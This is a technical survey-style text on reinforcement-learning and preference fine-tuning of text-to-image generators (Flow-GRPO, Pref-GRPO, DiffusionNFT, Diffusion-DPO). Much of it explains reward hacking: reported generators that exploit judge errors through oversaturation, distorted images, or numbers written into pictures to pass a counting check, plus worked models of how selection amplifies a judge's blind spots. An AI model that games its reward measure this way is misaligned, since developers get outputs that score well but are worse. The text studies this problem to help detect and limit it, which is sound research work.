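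The ratio allows several updates from one batch of pictures. It equals 1 at first and changes as the generator does. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes based on old pictures. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a picture has a positive advantage, making one of its steps more probable adds nothing to the objective once that step has become 20% more probable. For a picture with a negative advantage, the incentive to make a step less probable ends once it has become 20% less probable. If the developer makes new pictures before every update, the ratio is always 1. As *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out, clipping then has no effect, and the method reduces to an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty.

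Black and colleagues had already used such a ratio in the better of DDPO's two versions, which made four updates per batch. They needed a clip range of 0.0001, much smaller than usual in reinforcement learning.

### Making a flow model's sampler random

Flow models need one more change before this works. Their usual sampler follows the predicted velocity $v_\theta$, so each half-finished image leads to exactly one next image. The update therefore has no bell-shaped distribution whose mean it can move, and samples vary only because of their starting noise. Liu and colleagues also note that computing the probabilities in the ratio takes a lot of computation when the sampler is deterministic.

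Their solution, which *Flash-GRPO* (2026) describes as common to Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, is to add fresh noise at every step and compensate for it. With $t$ running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean picture) and a step length of $h$, the new sampler is

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + h\left[ v_\theta - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{2(1-t_i)}\,\big(x_i - t_i\, v_\theta\big) \right] + \sigma_i \sqrt{h}\; z$$

where $z$ is a fresh sample of standard noise. The expression $x_i - t_i v_\theta$ is the generator's estimate of the noise in the current picture. The sampler removes a little more of this old noise than it otherwise would, which makes room for the new noise. In the limit of very small steps, the distribution of half-finished pictures at each time is the same as with the original sampler. Individual pictures take random paths, but the generator as a whole still produces the same range of pictures. Liu and colleagues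 found that 40-step pictures from the two samplers looked the same.

With very little noise, the pictures in a group varied too little and the reward rose slowly. With too much, the pictures became badly degraded and received no reward, and training failed.

Liu and colleagues also made training more than four times faster, without lowering the final reward, by generating the training pictures with 10 denoising steps instead of 40. The 10-step pictures had blurred details and shifted colours, but they were good enough to show which pictures in a group were better than the others. After training, users still generate pictures with 40 steps.

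Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a generator with 2.5 billion parameters, from 0.63 to 0.95, and its accuracy at rendering text from 0.59 to 0.92. Both rewards came from programmed checks. Training on prompts for two to four objects also raised the generator's accuracy on prompts for five or six, from 0.13 to 0.48.

*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) uses the deterministic sampler instead of the random one. It runs the sampler from slightly different copies of one starting noise and defines a substitute probability from the distances between the resulting paths.

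### When tiny differences become large advantages

The standard deviation in the advantage formula has a side effect. Suppose a judge gives four pictures of the same fox scores of 0.210, 0.212, 0.214 and 0.216. The mean is 0.213, so the deviations from it are −0.003, −0.001, 0.001 and 0.003. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.003^2 + 0.001^2 + 0.001^2 + 0.003^2}{4}} \approx 0.00224$$

Dividing by it multiplies every deviation by about 447.

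| Picture | Score | Deviation from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | −0.003 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.212 | −0.001 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.216 | 0.003 | 1.34 |

Scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 would produce the same advantages, although the gaps between them are a hundred times as large. The update therefore treats four nearly identical pictures of a fox as if one were excellent, one terrible and two in between.

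Normalising stops prompts with widely spread scores from dominating the training, and it keeps the updates large enough to learn from small but real differences. A gap of 0.006, though, may be smaller than the judge's error. Random errors tend to cancel over thousands of groups because they favour a different kind of picture each time, but a consistent bias remains. If the judge slightly overrates saturated colours, saturation will determine the ranking in groups where the pictures are otherwise equally good, and normalisation gives those groups full weight.

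Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and argue that it causes reward hacking. The size of the update contains a factor of $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of a group's scores. When they trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with Flow-GRPO, the pictures became oversaturated with HPSv2 as the reward and unnaturally dark with UnifiedReward, a VLM judge. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* credits GRPO with reducing the amplification of a judge's errors in language models, but the fox example shows how GRPO's normalisation can also magnify them.

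### Replacing scores with pairwise wins

Pref-GRPO keeps the group but changes what the judge does. A VLM compares the pictures two at a time, and each picture's reward is the fraction of comparisons it wins:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq k} \mathbb{1}(x_k \succ x_j)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the judge prefers picture $k$ to picture $j$, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues give three reasons for the change: win rates spread across the whole range from 0 to 1, small errors in a score no longer matter, and people find it easier to compare similar pictures than to score them.

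The fox pictures show a limit to the first reason. If the pairwise judge puts them in the same order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373. Pref-GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation, so the normalised advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The method can help only if the pairwise judge orders similar pictures more accurately, or if the original scores were unevenly spaced. Similar pictures are hard for pairwise judges too. Hu and colleagues found that even Gemini 3 Pro was less accurate on pairs from the same generator.

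The experiments favour Pref-GRPO. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts and tested it on 600 others. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether each picture met the requirements in its prompt. They did not use ImageReward as a training reward in any version.

| Training reward | Requirements met | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.3% | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8% | 1.34 |
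| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8% | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6% | 1.38 |
| Pairwise wins (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5% | 1.44 |

However, the comparison changes both the scoring method and the judge. The pairwise judge was UnifiedReward-Think, a version that reasons before it answers, while the other judges gave a score directly, so some of the gain may come from a better judge. Pairwise judging also takes more computation, because eight pictures need eight scores but form 28 pairs, and 24 pictures form 276.

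### DiffusionNFT

GRPO trains on the path from noise to picture, so it has to store the path and use a random sampler. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs only the finished pictures. It adds noise to each one, as in the generator's original training, and the score determines whether the generator learns to reproduce the picture or to avoid it.

The method first converts the raw score into a weight between 0 and 1:

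$$r = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r^{\text{raw}} - \mathrm{mean}}{Z},\; -1,\; 1\right)$$

The mean is the average for the prompt, and $Z$ sets the scale. The program then blends the finished picture $x$ with new noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t$, for which the correct velocity is $x - \epsilon$. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the velocity predicted by the copy of the generator that made the picture, and $v_\theta$ the one predicted by the generator in training. The loss is

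$$\mathcal{L} = r\,\big\|v^+ - (x-\epsilon)\big\|^2 + (1-r)\,\big\|v^- - (x-\epsilon)\big\|^2$$

with

$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\, v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\, v_\theta$$

When $\beta = 1$, $v^+$ is simply the new prediction. $v^-$ is its mirror image, equally far from the old prediction on the opposite side. Pulling the mirror image towards a bad picture pushes the real prediction away from it. For a single picture and noise sample, the loss is smallest at

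$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{\beta}\,\big(x - \epsilon - v_{\text{old}}\big)$$

A weight of 1 moves the generator towards the picture, a weight of 0 moves it away, and a weight of 0.5 leaves the old prediction unchanged.

The weights of the four fox pictures depend on $Z$. If $Z$ is the group's own standard deviation, the weights are 0, 0.28, 0.72 and 1, so the worst and best pictures count as complete failure and complete success. Zheng and colleagues note that $Z$ can instead be the standard deviation across all prompts. If that is 0.02, the weights are 0.425, 0.475, 0.525 and 0.575, and the group barely changes the generator. This magnifies small score differences less without requiring a new judge, but it also weakens the signal from small differences that are real.

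When Zheng and colleagues removed the loss on bad pictures, the rewards collapsed almost at once. Training was also unstable when they replaced the copy that makes the pictures with the newest version after every round, so they updated it gradually instead.

In direct comparisons on four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. DiffusionNFT is faster partly because it drops classifier-free guidance, which normally requires two predictions at each step. The original generator scored 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it, but training quickly made up the difference. Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT in 2026 to train larger generators, including FLUX.2-dev.

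### Learning from pairs without a reward model

All these methods need the generator to produce new images and a reward function to score them. Lai and colleagues say this kind of training is unstable and resource-intensive, and that the generator can exploit flaws in the reward function. Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted from a method for language models, instead trains on a fixed set of preference pairs.

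It starts from the objective of maximising reward minus a KL penalty. The generator that solves this problem exactly has a known form:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\; e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,c) = \beta \ln \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \ln Z(c)$$

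Any generator therefore implies a reward, which is high for pictures that it is more likely to produce than the original generator was. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) calls this an implicit reward model. DPO inserts it into the Bradley–Terry formula used to train ordinary reward models. The two pictures in a pair share a prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels, and the developer can fit the generator directly to the human choices.

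Nobody can compute the exact probability of a whole picture under a diffusion model, so Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead. The program adds noise to both pictures and measures how well the generator predicts that noise. Let $e_\theta(x)$ be the squared error of the generator in training and $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ that of the original. For a winning picture $x_w$ and a losing picture $x_l$, the loss set out in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) has the form

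$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\Big(-\lambda\,\big[\,(e_\theta(x_w) - e_{\text{ref}}(x_w)) - (e_\theta(x_l) - e_{\text{ref}}(x_l))\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda$ collects the constants. The loss falls when the generator becomes better at denoising the winner relative to the loser. Only the difference counts, so the loss can also fall while the generator gets worse at both, provided it gets worse at the loser faster. A variant called D3PO takes its half-finished pictures from the generator's own denoising process, as *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, rather than adding noise to finished ones.

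If people labelled the pairs, Diffusion-DPO involves no learned reward model whose errors the generator could exploit. The generator can still learn the annotators' biases, and fixed pairs don't include examples of faults that appear as the generator changes.

A learned judge can still be used to select preference pairs or to label them. Yang and colleagues used PickScore to choose which human-labelled pairs to keep. In one of their comparisons, Liu and colleagues used the judge's scores as labels, taking the highest- and lowest-scoring pictures in each group as the winner and loser for a DPO loss. Making new pairs with an updated generator every 40 steps worked better than making all of them with the original generator, though Flow-GRPO beat both versions. These labels don't record how far apart the two scores were. The foxes that scored 0.216 and 0.210 would be labelled the same way as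 pictures that scored 0.70 and 0.10, so if the judge misranks two nearly equal pictures, the generator is trained on the wrong label as if the gap were large.

### Cost and stability

| Method | Pictures used in training | What it needs from a judge | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods such as DRaFT | New pictures | Gradient of the score | Any differentiable sampler |
| DDPO and DPOK | New pictures | Score | Random |
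| Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO | New groups for each prompt | Score | Random |
| Pref-GRPO | New groups for each prompt | Pairwise choices | Random |
| DiffusionNFT | New groups for each prompt | Score | Any |
| Diffusion-DPO | Stored pairs | Nothing, or labels | None during training |

Gradient methods generally need the fewest new images, and AlignProp was much faster than DDPO in Prabhudesai and colleagues' comparison. Score-only methods don't have to backpropagate through the reward model or the whole chain of denoising steps, which is why Fan and colleagues chose a policy gradient. Diffusion-DPO avoids generating images when preference pairs already exist, but it has to compute predictions from both the generator and its original version.

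Among the score-only methods, group comparison (GRPO) seems more stable than DDPO on newer generators. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, gave both methods the same number of pictures per iteration. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDPO reached a GenEval score of 0.55 and GRPO 0.59. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO reached 0.96 but DDPO diverged, as it also did when the reward was the accuracy of text in the pictures.

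Liang and colleagues also addressed the problem that every step of a path receives the same advantage. They turned a copy of the generator into a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a half-finished picture. Training can then credit each step with the change in predicted reward. This raised the GenEval score slightly, to 0.98, but required training a second large network.

### Whether score-only training is harder to hack

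Training a generator only on the scores of its samples is plausibly less likely to teach it faint pixel patterns that exploit the reward model than training it on the reward model's gradient. The gradient shows how to change every pixel to raise the score fastest. A score-only method gets one number per picture and can reinforce only what appears in the generator's own random samples, where a precise pattern of faint pixel changes would almost never appear by chance.

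This protects against only some errors. Colour, brightness and background detail vary between ordinary pictures, so a group will usually contain one that is slightly more saturated than the others. If the judge overrates saturation, the update makes such pictures more common, and the next group is more saturated on average. Both kinds of training also aim for the highest expected score, so both push the generator towards pictures that the judge overrates.

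Liu and colleagues report very little reward hacking with Flow-GRPO when it includes a suitable KL penalty. They rely mainly on automatic metrics, such as ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. These may share errors with PickScore, the training reward in one of their experiments. Human evaluation was less favourable in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). People rated a version of Stable Diffusion 3 trained by Flow-GRPO on PickScore better than the original on aesthetics but worse on image quality. A version trained on the accuracy of text in its images did worse than the original on both.

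Zheng and colleagues also tested the released versions of Flow-GRPO. The one trained on PickScore scored 0.54 on GenEval, against 0.63 for the original generator, so it had got worse at following prompts about objects, counts and positions. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on HPSv2 lowered the share of prompt requirements met from 61.3% to 58.8%. Black and colleagues also found over-optimisation when they used DDPO to train a generator on ImageReward with four prompts. The separate aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to drop within 25,000 scored pictures, though they did not consider the problem severe.

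These results show that reward hacking can happen even when the gradient is hidden. They don't settle whether hiding it helps, because none of the experiments compares the two kinds of training at the same score from the judge. A fair test would be to train one generator both ways, stop both versions when they reach the same score, and ask people which pictures are better. Comparing them after equal training time would favour the slower method, since it would have had less chance to exploit the judge.

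Score-only training can also use judges that answer in text, which exposes generators to errors that gradient methods seldom encounter. DDPO's generator learned to score well with LLaVA on counting prompts by writing the number into the picture. Slow training gives some protection against reward hacking, but this protection weakens as the methods become faster. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on PickScore and, separately, on a judge fitted to about five million human votes. In both cases the score kept rising while actual quality soon levelled off and then fell.

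## Why optimisation finds the reward model's errors

Training an image generator on a reward model's gradient or on its scores alone can raise the score while the images get worse. The cause doesn't depend on training. The highest-scoring image in a large batch tends to be one that the reward model overrates, even if the model is right on average. The harm depends on how many images are compared and how large the model's errors can be.

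### Picking high scores also picks high errors

Write the judge's score $S$ for a picture as its true quality $Q$ plus an error $E$:

$$S = Q + E$$

Suppose a reward model's score is a picture's quality plus an error, and that across a generator's pictures for one prompt, quality and error are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model would then score the better of two random pictures higher 75% of the time, about as often as the best models agree with people on recent benchmarks.

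Now let the judge choose the best of 16 pictures. The highest of 16 normal values lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the chosen picture scores about 2.5. Its expected quality follows from

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)} = \frac{s}{2}$$

The chosen picture therefore has an expected true quality of about 1.25, and the other 1.25 points of its score are error. Errors average zero over all the pictures but not over the chosen ones, because a positive error makes a picture more likely to be chosen. A judge without errors would have chosen a picture with a true quality of 1.77 on average.

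With 100 pictures, the highest-scoring one scores about 3.5 and has a true quality of 1.8. With 1,000, it scores 4.6 and has a true quality of 2.3. Half of each increase in score comes from noise, but the selected picture still gets better. Gao and colleagues show that this holds when quality is normally distributed and the noise is independent of quality and either normal or tightly bounded. Such noise makes selection less effective but not harmful, so it can't explain why quality eventually falls.

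### A rare blind spot

Now suppose one picture in 1,000 has a defect that the judge wrongly rewards, giving the picture a score of 6 when its true value is −3. The other pictures follow the same distributions as before. A random pair of pictures would seldom include a defective one, so the judge's accuracy on a test set of such pairs would hardly change.

The chance that a batch of $n$ pictures contains at least one defect is $1 - 0.999^n$. Ordinary pictures almost never score above 6, so a defect nearly always wins if there is one. If $q_n$ is the expected quality of the winner among $n$ ordinary pictures, the expected quality with defects is approximately

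$$0.999^n\, q_n \;-\; 3\,(1 - 0.999^n)$$

| Pictures per prompt ($n$) | Chance of a defect in the batch | Expected score of the winner | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.5 | −1.1 |

Quality peaks at about 1.4, near $n = 60$. By about $n = 540$, the chosen picture is on average no better than one taken at random. The score rises throughout, and at $n = 16$ the defect has barely any effect, so a developer who tested only small batches would have no reason to expect quality to fall.

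A defect's rarity therefore protects against a blind spot in the reward model only when the search covers too few pictures for the defect to be likely to appear.

### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

Researchers usually measure how strongly a method has optimised by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its outputs and the original generator's. A KL penalty limits this same quantity. For best-of-$n$, this divergence has a simple formula.

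Let $u$ be the fraction of the generator's pictures that score below a given picture. For a randomly drawn picture, $u$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ pictures can win and the other $n-1$ must score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

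This is exact if no two pictures can tie. If they can, as the defects in the example can, it is an upper bound. It equals 1.8 for $n = 16$, 3.6 for $n = 100$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. Going from 16 to 1,000 pictures takes over 60 times as much computation but only about triples the bound.

The square root of the divergence, $d$, is a convenient scale. In the example without defects, the winner's true quality is about $0.93d$ for all three batch sizes, and its score is about twice that. Noise alone would therefore produce a straight line when true quality is plotted against $d$, and a downward bend suggests a worse problem, such as a blind spot.

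### Sorting a dataset and training a generator

We can use the same invented numbers to compare the ways developers use a reward model. Suppose a developer keeps the top-scoring 5% of a large dataset. The defects all score 6, so they all survive, and their share rises from 0.1% of the original data to 0.1/5, or 2%, of what remains. The kept pictures have an average true quality of about 1.4, so the filter has worked well even though the reward model overrates the defects.

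Keeping only a fraction $f$ of the images can multiply a defect's share by at most $1/f$, which is 20 here. Best-of-$n$ can multiply it by at most $n$. A very strict filter is therefore more dangerous. LAION's threshold of 6.5 kept only 0.03% of the English-captioned images, and a filter that strict would leave almost only defective images in this example.

Policy optimisation can repeat the selection on images from the generator it has already updated. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) used both single and repeated selection on Stable Diffusion 2.1. For single selection, the researchers generated 100 images per prompt, kept the 10 with the highest scores and fine-tuned the generator on them. Keeping one image in ten can raise a defect's share of the images tenfold at most. For repeated selection, they used DDPO, which keeps drawing new images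 from the generator as it changes.

Suppose the generator learns to imitate its best-of-16 pictures perfectly, and the developer then repeats the process with the new generator. The defect's share of outputs rises from 0.1% to 1.6% in the first round and to about 23% in the second. Three rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of $16^3 = 4{,}096$ pictures from the original generator, and about 94% of the final outputs have the defect. Real training imitates imperfectly and usually takes smaller steps, but each step can still build on the last.

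A KL penalty limits this growth. As in the derivation of Diffusion-DPO, the ideal generator under a penalty of strength $\beta$ weights each picture's original probability by $e^{S/\beta}$. This makes a defect about 129 times as common when $\beta = 1$ and about 749 times as common when $\beta = 0.5$.

| Use of the score | Defects in the result | Expected score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
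| None | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Keep the top 5% of a dataset | 2% | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Best of 16 | 1.6% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Ideal training with a KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 13% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Ideal training with a KL penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 75% | 5.5 | −1.7 |
| Three rounds of imitating the best of 16 | 94% | 6.0 | −2.6 |

Best-of-16 and training with $\beta = 1$ reach nearly the same average score, but the trained generator produces eight times as many defects. Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference how far a defective image outscores the runner-up. Training weights images exponentially by score, so it favours extreme scores much more.

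Training can also expose errors in the reward model that sorting rarely encounters, although the comparison assumes that both encounter the same errors at the same rate. A photograph collection contains few of the strange pictures that a generator can learn to make, and training on the reward model's gradient can find high-scoring patterns that would almost never appear in a random sample.

### Gao and colleagues' scaling laws for language models

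Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimisation against a judge continues. Doing this with people would have required a large number of judgements, because the effects are small and a curve needs many points. They instead used a reward model with six billion parameters as a "gold" standard in place of human judgement. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. This produced 100,000 labelled comparisons, 10% of which the researchers kept for testing.
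2. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, two formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

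$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and $\beta$ is not the weight of a KL penalty. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. A smaller $\beta$ makes both peaks higher and moves them to larger $d$.

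The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers. They then tested it on batches of up to 60,000, and its predictions held. This makes it less likely that the formula merely fits the data used to choose it.

The paper links $\alpha$ to ordinary noise, which lowers the slope of the gold score from the start. It attributes $\beta$ mostly to the proxy's failures on answers unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The invented judge that adds 15 points for every step of colour saturation fails in the same way.

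Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Training proxies on more comparisons also gave better gold scores, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Enlarging the optimised language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. The larger model gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

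Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach a given gold score. A change to the outputs can increase the divergence without affecting the reward, so the same KL value does not mean the same amount of optimisation under different methods. At equal proxy scores, the methods' gold scores were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

The main weakness of the design is that its gold model is itself a reward model. The experiment shows how a small reward model differs from a larger one, but not how the larger one differs from what people want. If both models share an error, the gold score rises along with the proxy score and the experiment doesn't detect the error.

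*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Removing the explicit reward model therefore doesn't remove over-optimisation, at least for language models. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the study's results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

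### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They consider independent responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response has a probability $p$ of being a possible answer to a given prompt. A policy may use $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from a policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its expected gain in true reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

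$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

A policy that stays within divergence $K$ cannot gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information is. The data set a separate limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ are possible answers to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response. So the policy can at most pick the highest-valued of about $2pM$ candidates, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal values is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$.

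Comparing every pair in a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses comes within a constant factor of this limit. The limit has the same form if the labels are noisy in the way that the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

The safe budget is therefore $K \approx \ln(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information unused, while a larger one risks optimising the judge's errors. For best-of-$n$, where $K$ is about $\ln n - 1$, the useful batch size grows in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

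Collecting more comparisons raises the greatest possible gain only modestly, though. If $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on language models, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the batch size at which the gold score peaked. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself.

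The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for the square root. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0% of the variation in the same test and fitted slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. These fits concern the height of the peak, so they support the budget rule only indirectly.

A developer also can't apply the rule from a dataset's size alone, because nobody knows $p$ for a real reward model and the theory assumes that it is the same for every response. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model, but didn't train a policy or test human preferences.

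### What experiments with images have shown

Selecting among images favours mistakes that the judge overlooks. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) had a VLM pick the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for each of 398 prompts. People then checked whether the chosen images matched their prompts. A second VLM, from a different family, passed 34.7% of the chosen images that people had marked wrong. For comparison, it passed 18.8% of the wrong images from a version of the generator trained by Flow-GRPO on GenEval, where the first VLM had not selected the images. The first VLM had preferred each chosen image to 15 others, so the mistakes that remained were ones that looked right to a VLM.

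Selection still helped. By a stricter test that combined two automatic judges, 41.2% of single images were correct, compared with 58.8% of those the VLM chose from batches of 16. Choosing from 32 images added only 1.5 percentage points. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of prompts, so the VLM often failed to choose a correct image when one was available. These batches are too small to show whether quality would eventually fall as the number of images grew.

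*Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Evaluation* (2026) measured more directly how often the judge's noise determined the choice. Its researchers generated several possible visual futures and chose among them by a measure of geometric consistency. They counted a choice as false if the winner scored much better than a nearly identical candidate, since such a gap could hardly reflect a difference in quality. The rate of false choices rose from 7% with 2 candidates to 12% with 8 and 32% with 16.

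A threshold that is safe for single images can also fail when a system keeps generating images until one passes. In *Calibrate What You SHIP*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) used individual images from FLUX.1-dev to set a threshold, aiming for an average loss of at most 0.30 among those that passed. They then allowed several attempts at each prompt and released the first image that passed. The loss, measured by a different VLM, rose from 0.234 with up to 4 attempts to 0.310 with up to 16, above the target.

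Extra attempts give bad images more chances to pass. They also yield passing images for more of the difficult prompts, where a passing image is more likely to be wrong. The final figure exceeds the target by little enough that chance could explain the difference. When Yin and colleagues set the threshold using the images that the whole search released, the loss with 16 attempts was 0.162, but the system returned an image for 44% of prompts instead of 57%.

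Selecting images for one quality can also make another worse. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) calls this kind of failure "verifier hacking". According to *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), that paper found that choosing images by aesthetic score can worsen their CLIP scores, and vice versa. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) found a similar conflict when choosing the best of 195 images. On prompts that combined several objects and attributes, ImageReward and a VLM gave the best results and the least hacking. ImageReward still fails on some prompts, such as one in *Flash-BoN* (2026) that asked for a plate without a banana, where it gave its top score to a picture with one.

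Among studies of trained image generators, *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to Gao and colleagues' design. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on three different rewards, without a KL penalty. Its gold score was the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each scaled so that the original generator scored 1.

| Training reward | Reward before training | Reward after training | Gold score after training |
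|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy of text in the image | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 1.16 |

When GenEval or text accuracy was the reward, the gold score fell as training continued, so the pattern seen in language models can also occur in image generators. Training on PickScore raised the gold score by 16%, but the researchers found distorted bodies and nearly identical faces in the images. Evidently, either the three gold judges did not detect these faults or other improvements outweighed them in the score.

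Evidence that larger image judges resist hacking better is less direct. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained judges with between 1 and 26 billion parameters. Late in training, generators optimised against the larger judges produced pictures with more varied scores. The paper treats this as a sign of less hacking, because a collapsed generator makes uniform pictures with high scores. Varied scores don't show that the pictures are good, but the paper also reports better pictures with larger judges, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' results for language models.

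Neither study fits human-rated quality as a function of KL divergence, so it is unclear whether Gao and colleagues' formulas hold for image generators, or how many comparisons a given amount of training would require.

### Which errors more comparisons can reduce

A reward model's errors have at least three sources, and more preference data helps with them to different degrees.

Some of the reward model's error is noise. Annotators disagree and make mistakes, and a limited dataset leaves the network's scores partly to chance. More comparisons, or more votes on each pair, reduce this error. In the invented example without defects, halving the standard deviation of the error would raise the true quality of the best of 16 from 1.25 to 1.58. A perfect judge would reach 1.77, so halving it would provide most of the possible gain.

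**Shift away from the training images.** Strong optimisation moves a generator towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data. More comparisons help only if they include such outputs. In the example, 1,000 random pairs would contain about two defective pictures. If each pair instead included the winner of a best-of-1,000 search, about 630 pairs would contain one. People would reject most of those pictures, and the judge could learn from their choices. Further optimisation might then exploit a different error in the judge, so the developer might have to collect comparisons again.

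**Properties the judge cannot represent.** Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a reward model as a lossy compression of human aims, which can give the same score to outputs of very different quality. Suppose that a judge computes its score from features $\phi$ of the picture and prompt. With unlimited comparisons of ordinary images, the best it could do is predict the average quality of the pictures that share those features. The error that remains is

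$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Q \mid \phi)\big]$$

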